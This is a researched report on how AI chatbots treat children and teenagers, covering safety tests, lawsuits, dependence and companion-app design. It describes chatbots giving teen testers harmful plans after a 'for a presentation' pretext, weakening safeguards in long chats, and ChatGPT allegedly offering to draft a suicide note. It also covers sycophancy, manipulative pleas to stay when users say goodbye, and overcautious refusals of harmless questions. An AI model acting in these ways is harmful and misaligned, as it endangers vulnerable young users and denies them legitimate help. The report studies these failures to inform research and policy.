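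Summaries of this study seem to contradict one another because they cover different kinds of chatbot. Saha and colleagues write that nearly 80% of responses were inappropriate and only 10% referred the teenager to support, but those figures are for companion chatbots alone. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* gives a figure of about 25% without a referral, which is for general-purpose chatbots. The overall figure of 46.7% is the least useful because it depends on how many chatbots of each kind the researchers included. Most teenagers use ChatGPT rather than a companion app, so the general-purpose figures are closer to what they would encounter.

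"Appropriate" here means the top score on a three-point scale, so the other 78% of companion responses include mediocre ones as well as dangerous ones. Some were clearly bad, such as one chatbot's reply to the sexual assault scenario: "I fear your actions may have attracted unwanted attention." Brewster told Science News that overall quality is hard to judge because nobody compared the chatbots with clinicians.

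Even so, the gap between the two kinds of chatbot is too large to be due to chance. It is also consistent with the companies' policies, since all ten general-purpose chatbots had rules on self-harm content, compared with seven of the 15 companions.

### When the tester asks for something harmful

*Fake Friend* (2025), by the campaign group the Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes a harsher test of ChatGPT alone. Researchers posed as vulnerable 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They also sent prepared prompts repeatedly and collected 1,200 responses, of which they classed 638, or 53%, as harmful. Some accounts give 44%, but that figure is for the self-harm persona only. Nearly half of the harmful responses led to a follow-up message that encouraged more of the same behaviour, according to Education Week (2025).

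The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations. Its report, published by PBS as *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025), found that ChatGPT typically warned against the activity and then gave a detailed, personalised plan for it. When ChatGPT refused, the researchers wrote that the question was "for a presentation" or for a friend, and it then often answered. Some people who give that explanation are telling the truth, but a 13-year-old who has just described harming herself should still not get the answer.

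The 53% is a failure rate for requests designed to elicit harmful content, so it doesn't mean that half of ChatGPT's advice to teenagers was dangerous. It also isn't comparable with Brewster and colleagues' results, because their invented teenagers described an emergency and needed help.

### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

Most tests use a single message, but a teenager may mention poor sleep on Monday, a quarrel on Wednesday and feeling hopeless on Friday. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford's Brainstorm Lab therefore tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI with both single messages and extended conversations. They covered 13 mental health conditions and used teen accounts where available.

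Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) reports that chatbots responded much better than earlier versions when a teenager explicitly mentioned suicide in a single message. They generally took the statement seriously, gave crisis contacts and suggested a trusted adult. In longer conversations, their performance "degraded dramatically". They missed symptoms spread over several messages, followed side issues and stopped treating symptoms as serious when the teenager played them down. Meta AI recognised a symptom of an eating disorder that a tester described, but discussed stomach trouble instead after the tester blamed an upset stomach. Gemini responded enthusiastically when a tester who had described symptoms of psychosis claimed to have built a tool that predicted the future.

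Part of the reason is probably how a model produces text. A worrying sentence from an hour ago is only a small part of the long text the model works from, and dozens of friendly replies make another friendly reply more likely. Developers can train against this, and the same test suggests that this can work. When a tester described an impulsive tattoo and then a sudden wish to leave school, Claude connected the two and repeatedly urged the tester to talk to a counsellor, whereas Meta AI called a semester away "a manageable break".

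The research review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which unsafe content increased as conversations went on. In another study it cites, researchers first stated clearly that the user was at high risk, then presented their questions as hypothetical or academic. Most models soon answered anyway. Neither study was specifically about minors, but the findings matter for them because adolescents often disclose distress indirectly and gradually.

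Education Week reports that OpenAI objected that Common Sense Media's assessment did not reflect all its safeguards, including break reminders and alerts to parents when a teenager is in acute distress. This is a fair objection to judging the whole product by this test, and Common Sense Media acknowledges that it did not evaluate parental notifications. But alerts also depend on detecting distress, which the chatbots often failed to do in long conversations.

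### Tests in 2026

Newer tests still find serious failures. In *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety*, Herlin reports results from KORA, a project that measures how safe AI is for children. On average, the 32 models failed in nearly half of the scenarios and scored only 28% on handling mental health. Newer models were not consistently safer. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored nearly 40 points higher than GPT-4o, but GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5.2.

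KORA tested 32 models twice, the second time telling each one that it was talking to a child of a particular age. All of them improved, by an average of 26 points. Much unsafe advice therefore comes from models responding as if the user were an adult, and developers could reduce it by giving the model the user's age. But scores for psychological and emotional safety rose by only 14 points, probably because a user's age does not show whether they are ill.

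KORA then tested finished products in *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*. An AI system posing as a child held 1,144 conversations with 11 apps, and another AI system graded the conversations and failed 47% of them. Most apps handled explicit dangers such as sexual abuse well, but seven of the 11 coached the simulated child on how to get closer to a man in his twenties.

Children can also get such advice without opening a chatbot, because Google places AI-generated answers in its search results. Common Sense Media (2026) ran more than 2,600 searches from accounts set up for children aged 11 and 15. The answers missed clear signs of suicidal thoughts and sometimes made matters worse. They also validated disordered eating.

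Some of Google's answers recommended an eating disorder helpline that had permanently closed in 2023. KORA found that Meta AI also gave a teenager with anorexia a disconnected hotline number. A test that only checked whether a reply included a phone number would have counted these replies as safe.

In *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, Sheen, Mullarkey and colleagues examined chatbots' replies to invented adolescents who asked about eating, weight and appearance. They concluded that chatbots could be a supportive source of information, but that some replies contained potentially problematic material and vulnerable users needed to be better directed to support. The study was qualitative, so it gives no failure rate. None of the tests described here focuses on routine medical questions, such as whether a 12-year-old's stomach pain needs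 a doctor.

All these results go out of date quickly. Companies have released newer models since KORA and Common Sense Media ran their tests, and a fault found in one version may be gone or worse in the next.

### What testers posing as teenagers can show

A simulation can show that a product will give a dangerous reply to an account that belongs to a 13-year-old. Testers can also send the same prompts to several products to compare them, or to one product before and after an update to check whether the update helped. Nobody could ethically run such tests on suicidal children.

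Testers can't establish how often real children get such replies. Zuromski and colleagues, who work for the American helpline Crisis Text Line, found no study of real conversations between young people and chatbots about suicide, and none that followed young users to see whether chatbots changed their risk of suicide or willingness to seek help. Adults wrote the prompts and decided what counted as a good reply. KORA's simulated children make testing cheaper, but KORA acknowledges that they may not talk as real children do.

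Another problem is that many tests count a reply as a success if it gives a crisis number. In a study of adults who had used chatbots in a crisis, none had called the line a chatbot suggested, and some found the suggestion distressing. Chatbots can also be too cautious. Zuromski and colleagues cite research in which chatbots refused to answer harmless questions such as "What is suicide?", and a study in which only 4% of replies to suicide-related questions contained evidence-based prevention advice. A chatbot trained to refuse every difficult question might score well on some tests without helping anyone.

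Even a very low failure rate would matter because so many young people ask.

McBain and colleagues' second survey implies that about 3.5 million Americans aged 12 to 21 ask a chatbot for mental health advice at least monthly. Suppose each of them sends one message a month that needs a careful answer, and chatbots answer 99% of these messages safely. There would be 35,000 unsafe replies a month, or 420,000 a year. If chatbots answered 99.9% safely, there would be 42,000 a year.

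These failure rates are invented, and an unsafe reply does not necessarily cause injury. Most recipients would probably ignore it or ask someone else. But if safeguards are weakest in long, ambiguous conversations, more of the unsafe replies would go to young people who confide in a chatbot for hours.

### The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Two lawsuits concern boys who died after such conversations. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of talking to a companion chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind it in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. According to Zuromski and colleagues, the chatbot discussed suicide with him at length without encouraging him to talk to his family or a professional.

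The two sides agreed to settle before any final ruling on the company's free-speech defence, so no court decided whether the chatbot contributed to his death.

Adam Raine, the 16-year-old after whom California named Adam's Law, died by suicide in 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August that year. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) accuses them of defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. The parents allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious Adam's conversations with ChatGPT were but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of his safety. The parents' lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the trial would be about whether OpenAI "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market".

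Zuromski and colleagues report further allegations that ChatGPT discouraged the teenager from telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts and offered to draft a suicide note. The complaint also contends that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). On the day the parents sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including easier access to emergency services.

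In its formal answer that November, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. The company's two main arguments, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), were that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told the chatbot he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it.

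The two accounts are partly compatible. A chatbot could recommend help 100 times and still produce dangerous replies in between, which is another reason not to measure safety by counting referrals. A history of suicidal thoughts makes it harder to show what caused a death, but the conversations could still have made things worse. Each side has emphasised different parts of the chat history, and a jury would have to weigh all of it.

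The courts may take a long time to decide whether ChatGPT contributed to Adam Raine's death. In early 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 cases against OpenAI, and paused them until a trial judge was assigned (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). The Raine case is one of the 12 (Superior Court of California, 2026). Lawyers filed four more suits in October and expected them to join the same proceeding (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). By early December there was no sign of a trial date or a ruling on ChatGPT's role in Raine's death. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October are pursuing separate cases.

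### What young people gain from the advice

In McBain and colleagues' first survey, 92.7% of young people who had sought mental health advice from chatbots found it somewhat or very helpful. The figure was almost the same in the second survey, but only a quarter chose "very helpful". McBain and colleagues warn that users may like the flattery rather than the quality of the advice. A teenager might well call a conversation helpful even if the chatbot missed the signs of an eating disorder.

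ITIF also makes the stronger argument that chatbots are available when other help is not. In one year, 18% of Americans aged 12 to 17 had a major depressive episode, and 40% of them received no mental health care. A chatbot also costs little or nothing. Neugnot-Cerioli adds that chatbots can help teenagers rehearse difficult conversations, which may be most useful to those who have trouble reaching a trusted adult.

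These surveys don't support the fear that chatbots replace professional care, though other evidence gives it some support. Young people who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health were more likely to have asked a chatbot than respondents overall (27.7% against 19.2%), perhaps because they had more problems to discuss. A single survey can't show whether other young people put off seeing a doctor because a chatbot had reassured them.

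There is very little evidence that chatbots prevent suicide. In one study of adult students who used an AI companion, 3% reported that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. Zuromski and colleagues found no comparable research on minors. Text helplines staffed by people reduce distress in the short term, but there is also too little evidence to show that they reduce suicidal thoughts and behaviour. It would be unreasonable to expect chatbots to prove more than helplines can, but it is reasonable to demand that they not make a crisis worse.

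Chatbots built for mental health do not necessarily give better advice. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a review of research on adolescents and young adults, cites a trial in which users often found a chatbot's content irrelevant or too generic. Common Sense Media and the Stanford psychiatrists tested five AI therapy apps in more than 3,100 exchanges for *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026). They rated Wysa, one of the most popular, an "unacceptable" risk because it failed to recognise psychiatric emergencies. Two others, Earkick and Youper, disappeared from app stores during the tests, leaving more than 3 million users without support or a referral.

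The remaining two, Alongside and Sonar, are school apps with human staff behind the AI. When testers simulated a crisis, a trained person reached the test account's guardian by phone within 15 minutes. This arrangement is harder to offer to millions of teenagers than a chatbot alone, and calling a guardian could endanger a child who is being abused at home. But it does not rely on a distressed teenager to make a call, and the person who calls the guardian can ask questions that the chatbot missed.

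## Do chatbot friendships cause dependence or relieve loneliness?

A teenager who gets comfort from a chatbot one night may come back the next night for company. Supporters of bans expect such friendships to leave children more isolated, while some teenagers say that a chatbot makes them feel less alone. A survey might well find that heavy users are lonelier than other children, but that would fit any of three causal stories:

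| Story | What happens to a child | If researchers gave chatbots to a random half of a group | If the chatbot disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots deepen isolation | Spends evenings with a chatbot and drifts away from friends | That half would become lonelier | Loneliness would eventually fall |
| Chatbots fill a gap | Has few friends and feels less alone with a chatbot | That half would become less lonely | Loneliness would rise |
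| Lonely children use chatbots more | Turns to a chatbot out of loneliness, which stays the same | The halves would not differ | Loneliness would not change for long |

Even if chatbots relieve loneliness, heavy users could still be lonelier than average because they were much lonelier to begin with. Randomly choosing half of a group of children to have a chatbot gives the clearest answer, since the two halves would differ only in whether they had one. Repeated surveys of the same children are the next best method because they can show whether loneliness or heavy use came first.

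Both stories may also be true, but of different children. If a chatbot made 20 out of 100 children five points lonelier and another 20 five points less lonely, the average would not change, and a trial that reported only the average would show neither effect.

### How a chatbot could displace friends

Suppose a 14-year-old boy has just moved to a new school and installs a companion app. People who fear isolation expect something like this:

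1. The chatbot answers within seconds, even at midnight, so it becomes the easiest place to take a bad day.
2. It mostly agrees with him. A friend might tell him that he had been rude to a classmate, but a sycophantic chatbot takes his side.
3. Nobody in the conversation can laugh at him or tell the class, so he confides more than he would to a person.
4. He learns that opening the app quickly makes him feel better, and he starts doing it whenever he is sad or bored.
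5. The hours have to come from somewhere. If he watches less television, he loses little. If he stops eating lunch with classmates, he makes fewer friends and has more reason to open the app.

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, explain why the third step can feel like a relationship. The chatbot's replies fit what the user has just written, its memory gives them a shared history, and its persona seems to have feelings. Knowing that the chatbot is artificial does not always stop this feeling. One user in their study felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because doing so seemed to hurt the chatbot.

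Like Radesky and colleagues, Neugnot-Cerioli expects constant agreement from chatbots to harm teenagers' social skills over time, because it deprives them of the awkward feedback that teaches those skills. When a teenager's joke falls flat, for example, he discovers that he misjudged his audience and tries something else next time. This argument comes from developmental research and consultations with experts, and no experiment has yet shown that teenagers who use chatbots lose social skills.

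Practising social skills with a chatbot might also help. In Robb and Mann's survey for Common Sense Media, nearly 40% of the teenagers who used AI companions said they had applied skills they practised with them in real-life situations. These are the teenagers' own reports, and those who feel more confident about starting conversations may not have become better at them.

### What teenagers describe on Reddit

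The most detailed evidence about minors comes from the discussion site Reddit. Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, analysed 318 posts from a Character.AI forum by users who said they were 13 to 17. Some posts fit more than one of these descriptions:

| What the teenagers described | Posts |
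|---|---|
| Frustration at being unable to stop or cut down | 60 |
| Strong emotional bonds with characters | 43 |
| Putting Character.AI ahead of everything else | 40 |
| Lost relationships and growing isolation | 24 |
| Quitting and then returning | 15 |

One teenager skipped classes to use the app and spent every school break and lunch on it. Another skipped meals and slept badly. A third reported 89 hours of screen time in one week, nearly 13 hours a day.

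These posts include examples of all three causal explanations. One teenager stopped answering the friend who had introduced them to Character.AI, which looks like displacement. Another felt more stable with parental characters because their own parents often seemed to dislike them, which looks like filling a gap. A third had used the app only occasionally until they became depressed, which suggests that distress led to heavier use. In 18 posts, teenagers said they used the app less once they had new friends, a relationship or other priorities. One saw no reason to role-play with a bot after getting a boyfriend.

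Posts like these show that some teenagers find it very hard to stop, but not how many. The researchers searched for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "quit", so they were bound to find teenagers who felt addicted. Someone who chats happily for half an hour a day has little reason to write such a post. The 318 posts came from 291 accounts, on a forum with more than 2.5 million members of unknown ages. Those teenagers could be a tiny unhappy minority, or the few who speak up among many more who struggle to stop.

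In the newer, broader study, Namvarpour and colleagues started with 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities and used a language model to pick out those probably written by teenagers. After further filtering, they analysed quotations from 3,930 posts. Guilt, stigma, trouble with schoolwork and loss of control came up in 1,730 posts, and the comfort of having someone always available in 1,553.

Teenagers in this larger collection also described benefits. One tried out different pronouns with a chatbot before using them with people, and another practised romantic conversations and then confessed to a crush. But one said that real people now struggled to meet the expectations they had formed from talking to the chatbot. The researchers inferred ages from the text without verifying them, and they warn against using the posts to estimate how common such experiences are or to determine what caused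 them.

*What Parents Can See* (2026), a comparison of parenting and teenage forums on Reddit, found that concerns about chatbots taking the place of people came up at about the same rate in both groups, roughly 9%. Parents mostly described children who had stopped talking to them, rather than children who had lost friends. One parent asked why a child would bring anything to a parent, who might refuse, when a chatbot companion never will. A 15-year-old who confides less in her parents may be growing up normally, so parents' accounts alone are weak evidence that a chatbot has replaced anyone.

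### Whether distress or heavy use comes first

Following the same children over time can show which change came first. For *AI Technology panic* (2024), Huang, Lai and colleagues surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents, aged 13 on average, about their anxiety, depression and dependence on AI in spring 2022 and again that autumn.

Roughly speaking, among teenagers who were equally dependent on AI in spring, those who were more anxious or depressed tended to be more dependent by autumn. But among teenagers who were equally distressed in spring, those who were more dependent on AI were no more likely to be distressed by autumn. Distress seemed to lead to dependence partly because distressed teenagers used AI to escape their problems and for social contact. Using it for entertainment or practical tasks did not explain the link.

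This supports the third story better than the first. Huang and colleagues concluded that excessive panic about AI dependence was unnecessary, but the study is a weak basis for reassurance today. Both surveys took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when "AI" mostly meant voice assistants and much simpler chatbots. The researchers also measured anxiety and depression rather than loneliness, and the half year between surveys may be too short for friendships to fade. Even then, the share of adolescents they classed as dependent rose from 17% to 24%.

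*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review published in September by Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), calls longitudinal evidence on adolescents "especially limited" and gives the study by Huang and colleagues as its example. Across all the research reviewed, including studies of adults, distress preceded heavy use more consistently than it followed it. The reviewers think the influence may run both ways, with problematic use making existing troubles worse.

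Some of those troubles begin at home. According to *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, adolescents who had suffered emotional abuse or were more anxious also reported more emotional dependence on AI. The survey took place only once, so it can't show which came first. But the result fits with the example of teenagers who built parental characters on Character.AI, and with Kim and colleagues' finding that adolescents with worse family relationships preferred a friendlier chatbot. Taking the chatbot away from such a child would not solve the original problem.

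### Experiments on adults

Researchers have run longer experiments on adults. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people, aged 40 on average, to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use text or one of two voice styles, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose. Four of the study's eleven authors worked at OpenAI.

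Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but participants also socialised slightly less. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or a change of season could explain both results. People who chatted longest each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent and socialising less, even after accounting for their earlier scores. But participants chose how long to chat, and a bad month could make someone both lonelier and keener to talk.

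The assigned topics had small but more informative effects. People assigned personal subjects ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. So a rule keeping chatbots off personal subjects would not necessarily reduce dependence. This result adjusts for how long people chatted, which the assigned topic itself affected, so it is less reliable than a direct comparison of the randomly assigned groups.

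*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a smaller trial that had the comparison group Fang and colleagues lacked. In it, 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day for 21 days or played word games. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. A lonely person who chooses a companion may become more attached to it than someone assigned one, but the result suggests that returning to an app is not always a sign of dependence.

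Flattery may matter more than the chatbot itself. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants in all. In the longest, 1,364 American adults either discussed personal matters with an assigned chatbot every other day for three weeks or had no chatbot. The assigned chatbot either affirmed whatever the user thought, stayed neutral or challenged the user.

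At the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. The difference is small. A randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time. The trial with word games could easily have missed an effect of that size. Ibrahim and colleagues also planned this measure as exploratory, so the result needs repeating.

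Participants with the sycophantic chatbot did not spend less time with other people, but they felt almost as well understood by the AI as by people. The gap was 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 for participants with the neutral chatbot. In a separate study, people who had just talked to a sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make a friend or relative understand them. This supports the account of the teenager whose chatbot had raised their expectations of real people, and it means that a chatbot could weaken friendships before a child spends any less time with friends.

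In the same experiment, people felt better after talking to the sycophantic chatbot than after talking to the neutral one, but the improvement did not grow over the three weeks. They felt increasingly understood by the chatbot, but not by other people. In another of the studies, participants tried all three versions, and 55% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. All this evidence comes from adults, and the harm measured so far is slight.

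*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 adult Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, those who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with people in person and had lower well-being, though both links were weak. Heavy use at the first survey did not directly predict lower well-being a year later. The researchers measured time with other people only at the second survey, so they can't tell whether chatbot use reduced that time or whether adults with little company used chatbots more.

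*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times. Those who felt more supported by chatbots were slightly less lonely at the next survey, but they also became more anxious about social interaction, and that anxiety predicted more loneliness later. Lonely people may gain the most in the short run. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which the link between companion use and higher well-being was strongest among the loneliest.

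A few minutes a day with a chatbot probably does little to raise or lower the average adult's loneliness. That is very little evidence about how chatting for five hours a night affects a 14-year-old. Researchers could not ethically assign a child to do that, but they could pay teenagers who already do to cut down for a month and see whether they become less lonely.

### When heavy use becomes dependence

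Hours of use are a poor measure of dependence on their own. A girl who spends three hours every Saturday writing stories with a Character.AI bot, sleeps well and sees her friends is a heavy user. A boy who uses the app for an hour a night but has missed school and reinstalled it five times is closer to dependence.

In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) define overreliance as reliance that becomes compulsive, excludes other people or reduces a user's ability to decide things alone. They looked for signs of this in 114 conversations that adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika, excluding those that were only role-play. They found at least one sign in 63% of the conversations but visible harm in only 10.5%.

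China's measures require companies to warn users who show signs of excessive dependence. But by these figures, a company that warned users at the first such sign would do so in about six times as many conversations as contained visible harm. Nguyen and colleagues recommend acting on recurring patterns instead. Transcripts can also miss harm, because a user may never mention the friends he has stopped seeing.

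Many of the teenagers on Reddit call themselves addicted. Researchers who take the word seriously often use a checklist of six components:

- the activity dominates a person's thoughts;
- it changes their mood;
- they need more of it over time;
- they feel bad without it;
- it conflicts with the rest of their life;
- they return to it after quitting.

Namvarpour and colleagues found examples of all six signs of addiction in the 318 posts. But they had sorted the posts by this checklist, and a teenager in love for the first time would show most of the same signs. She thinks about her boyfriend all day, feels better when he calls, misses him on holiday and neglects her homework. Researchers therefore can't use the checklist to tell addiction from attachment unless they also ask whether the activity does harm.

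Psychiatry has only a partial precedent for diagnosing dependence on chatbots. The World Health Organization's manual of diseases includes gaming disorder, while the American psychiatric manual lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition for further study, as Nagata and colleagues note. Neither manual has an equivalent diagnosis for chatbot use.

Existing questionnaires may also measure the wrong thing. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used general-purpose chatbots. The 74 who considered themselves dependent did not score as dependent on existing scales. They mostly meant that they used chatbots constantly and handed tasks over to them, and few used them to manage their feelings. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, describes studies of emotional dependence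 that draw on theories as different as behavioural addiction and romantic love. A headline about the share of teenagers "dependent on AI" could therefore refer to reliance on chatbots for schoolwork, emotional attachment to them, or both.

"Addiction" is a reasonable word for a teenager to use when asking for help, and adults should take it seriously. But it is premature as a diagnosis, and it could lead parents to treat the app as the whole problem when a child is lonely or depressed. "Emotional dependence" is a better term if it means a struggle to stop or real distress when the chatbot is gone, not just fondness.

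### When a companion changes or disappears

A company can end a chatbot friendship overnight by updating a model, tightening a filter or closing the service. Adults who lost the companion app Soulmate when it shut down reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping, according to research that Nguyen and colleagues cite. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o from the standard menu. Some users had grown attached to the older model's personality, and after a backlash OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

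The teenagers on Reddit describe similar losses. One woke to find the site down and had a panic attack. Another wrote that an update had effectively killed a character, and a third stayed awake, afraid that a chatbot "lover" would be gone by morning. Their distress shows that they were attached, but it doesn't prove that the attachment was harmful, since children also grieve when a dog dies.

Restrictions helped some teenagers leave. In 17 of the 318 posts, users said they had stopped using Character.AI because new filters made it dull or irritating. Others felt abandoned, including one user in Namvarpour and colleagues' larger study who wrote that the app had helped them manage their mental health and that they had lost access to it because they were a minor.

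Laws can cause the same kind of break. The GUARD Act's freeze on companion accounts would cut off the most attached teenagers on the same day as casual users. If a ban is right, legislators could still make it less painful by requiring companies to warn young users weeks ahead, reduce access gradually and point them to human support. Researchers have also proposed letting users take their chat histories with them. That might comfort a teenager who feels a friend is being erased, but it could help her rebuild the same character on an app with fewer safeguards.

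## Manipulation by chatbots and fraud against children

A teenager may stay up late with a companion chatbot because he enjoys it, or because the company designed it to be awkward to leave. Debates about manipulation often confuse such design with false statements that nobody planned and with crimes in which someone uses AI to deceive a child, even though different people are responsible for each.

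| Problem | Example | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative design | An app answers "goodnight" with a plea to stay | The company, which controls the design and earns money from it |
| Unintended deception | A chatbot playing a therapist claims to be a real person | Mainly the company, which didn't write the sentence but can test for such claims |
| Crime | Someone makes a fake nude image of a boy and demands money | The criminal, and perhaps toolmakers or platforms that neglected safeguards |

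### How companion apps profit from attachment

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so a user who stays longer is usually worth more. The incentive to keep users chatting has limits, because the company pays for the computing behind every reply, and a flat-fee subscriber who chats all night may cost more than she pays. The incentive is strongest where the company shows advertisements or sells individual extras.

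To see how apps turn attachment into revenue, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, examined Replika, Nomi, Linky, Paradot and HiWaifu in November 2025. One researcher followed a script in each app, first as a new user, then exploring the free version, and finally as a paying subscriber. Other team members reviewed the recordings and noted 276 examples of "dark patterns", meaning designs that benefit the company at the user's expense. The tactics included:

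- **Daily rewards:** Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users in-app currency for opening the app each day. Linky put the reward on its subscription screen, so users were likely to see the offer whenever they collected it.
- **Levels:** the same three apps scored the user's "relationship" with a character, and higher levels unlocked features such as more "intimacy".
- **Paid features:** Paradot told a user that a character was forming memories, then asked for an upgrade before showing them. All five apps had their own currency, which makes it harder to see how much real money one is spending.
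- **Claimed feelings:** characters professed a bond with the user soon after the first message. Replika placed the user's companion in the background of its subscription screens.
- **Prompts to disclose:** Replika showed users their companion's "diary", and some entries seemed designed to draw out personal information.

When the researcher announced a plan to unsubscribe and delete the app, most of the characters expressed sadness or asked for a justification.

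The researchers did not pose as children, and they studied what the apps offered rather than how users responded. They also sometimes disagreed about what counted as manipulation rather than marketing. Rewards for inviting a friend, for example, are common in ordinary shopping apps, but those apps don't involve a character the customer confides in.

Radesky and colleagues fear that a trusted "AI girlfriend or gaming buddy" could learn when a teenager is most susceptible to pressure to buy. They cite no case of this, but note that some platforms have decided to use chatbot conversations to target advertisements. *Beyond algorithms*, an article by Vosloo and Aptel (2025) for UNICEF's research office, describes a cycle in which a chatbot's flattery gets a child to reveal more, which lets the chatbot tailor its flattery and get the child to reveal even more.

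Their evidence that tailoring works comes from an experiment on Reddit in which AI accounts posed as people and adapted arguments to each user's apparent age, gender and politics. The AI's replies were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. The experiment did not involve children, and it measured changes of opinion rather than purchases.

### What companion apps reply to "goodbye"

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot, which they seldom do with a shopping app, so the company can tell exactly when they are about to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations from three chatbots. In the longest conversations, the share could exceed half.

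The researchers then tested how six popular apps responded. They sent each app 200 farewells, each after four short exchanges, and two of them classified the replies. In the five apps that sold companionship or entertainment, 37.4% of replies were manipulative:

- PolyBuzz: 59%
- Talkie: 57%
- Replika: 31%
- Character.AI: 26.5%
- Chai: 13.5%

The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced none. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. GPT-4o played the users, although the paper's summary calls the farewells "real". The replies came from the real apps, so they show how the products behaved with a new user, but not how often people receive such replies.

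To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults, aged 42 on average, chat with a purpose-built companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of six replies and measured how long the person stayed afterwards.

| Reply to the farewell | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral: a friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
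| Curiosity: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Restraint: the character grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Pressure: the character complains that it got no answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Neglect: "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

The paper's finding that manipulation increased engagement by "up to 14×" compares the number of messages people sent after the curiosity reply with the number they sent after a neutral goodbye. The ratio is large mainly because people who got a neutral goodbye hardly wrote anything. The most effective tactic kept people for about 80 more seconds.

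The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which participants had written back after a manipulative reply. In three-quarters of them, the person said again that they were leaving. In 43%, the person was polite to the chatbot, and some promised to come back later. Curiosity and anger helped explain why people kept writing, but enjoyment and guilt did not.

Guilt might matter more outside the laboratory, because these adults had known the chatbot for 15 minutes, whereas a teenager may have confided in the same character for months. A further experiment, with 1,160 adults, found that the curiosity reply worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship. But neither experiment measured what happens when a user gets such replies every night, and De Freitas and colleagues left the effects on adolescents to future research.

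Competition alone probably won't remove the most effective of these tactics, the curiosity reply, because customers hardly seem to mind it. In a final experiment, 1,137 adults read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app on a 100-point scale. They averaged 43 after the curiosity reply, compared with 46 after a neutral one. The averages were 74 after the restraint reply and 70 after the neglect reply, so customers may leave apps that use those two tactics.

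That tactic is also difficult to ban. New York's list of banned features includes emotional appeals to minors. "I exist solely for you" is clearly such an appeal, but "one more thing" expresses no emotion. Regulators could more easily require a chatbot to accept a goodbye. China requires services to stop promptly when a user asks to leave.

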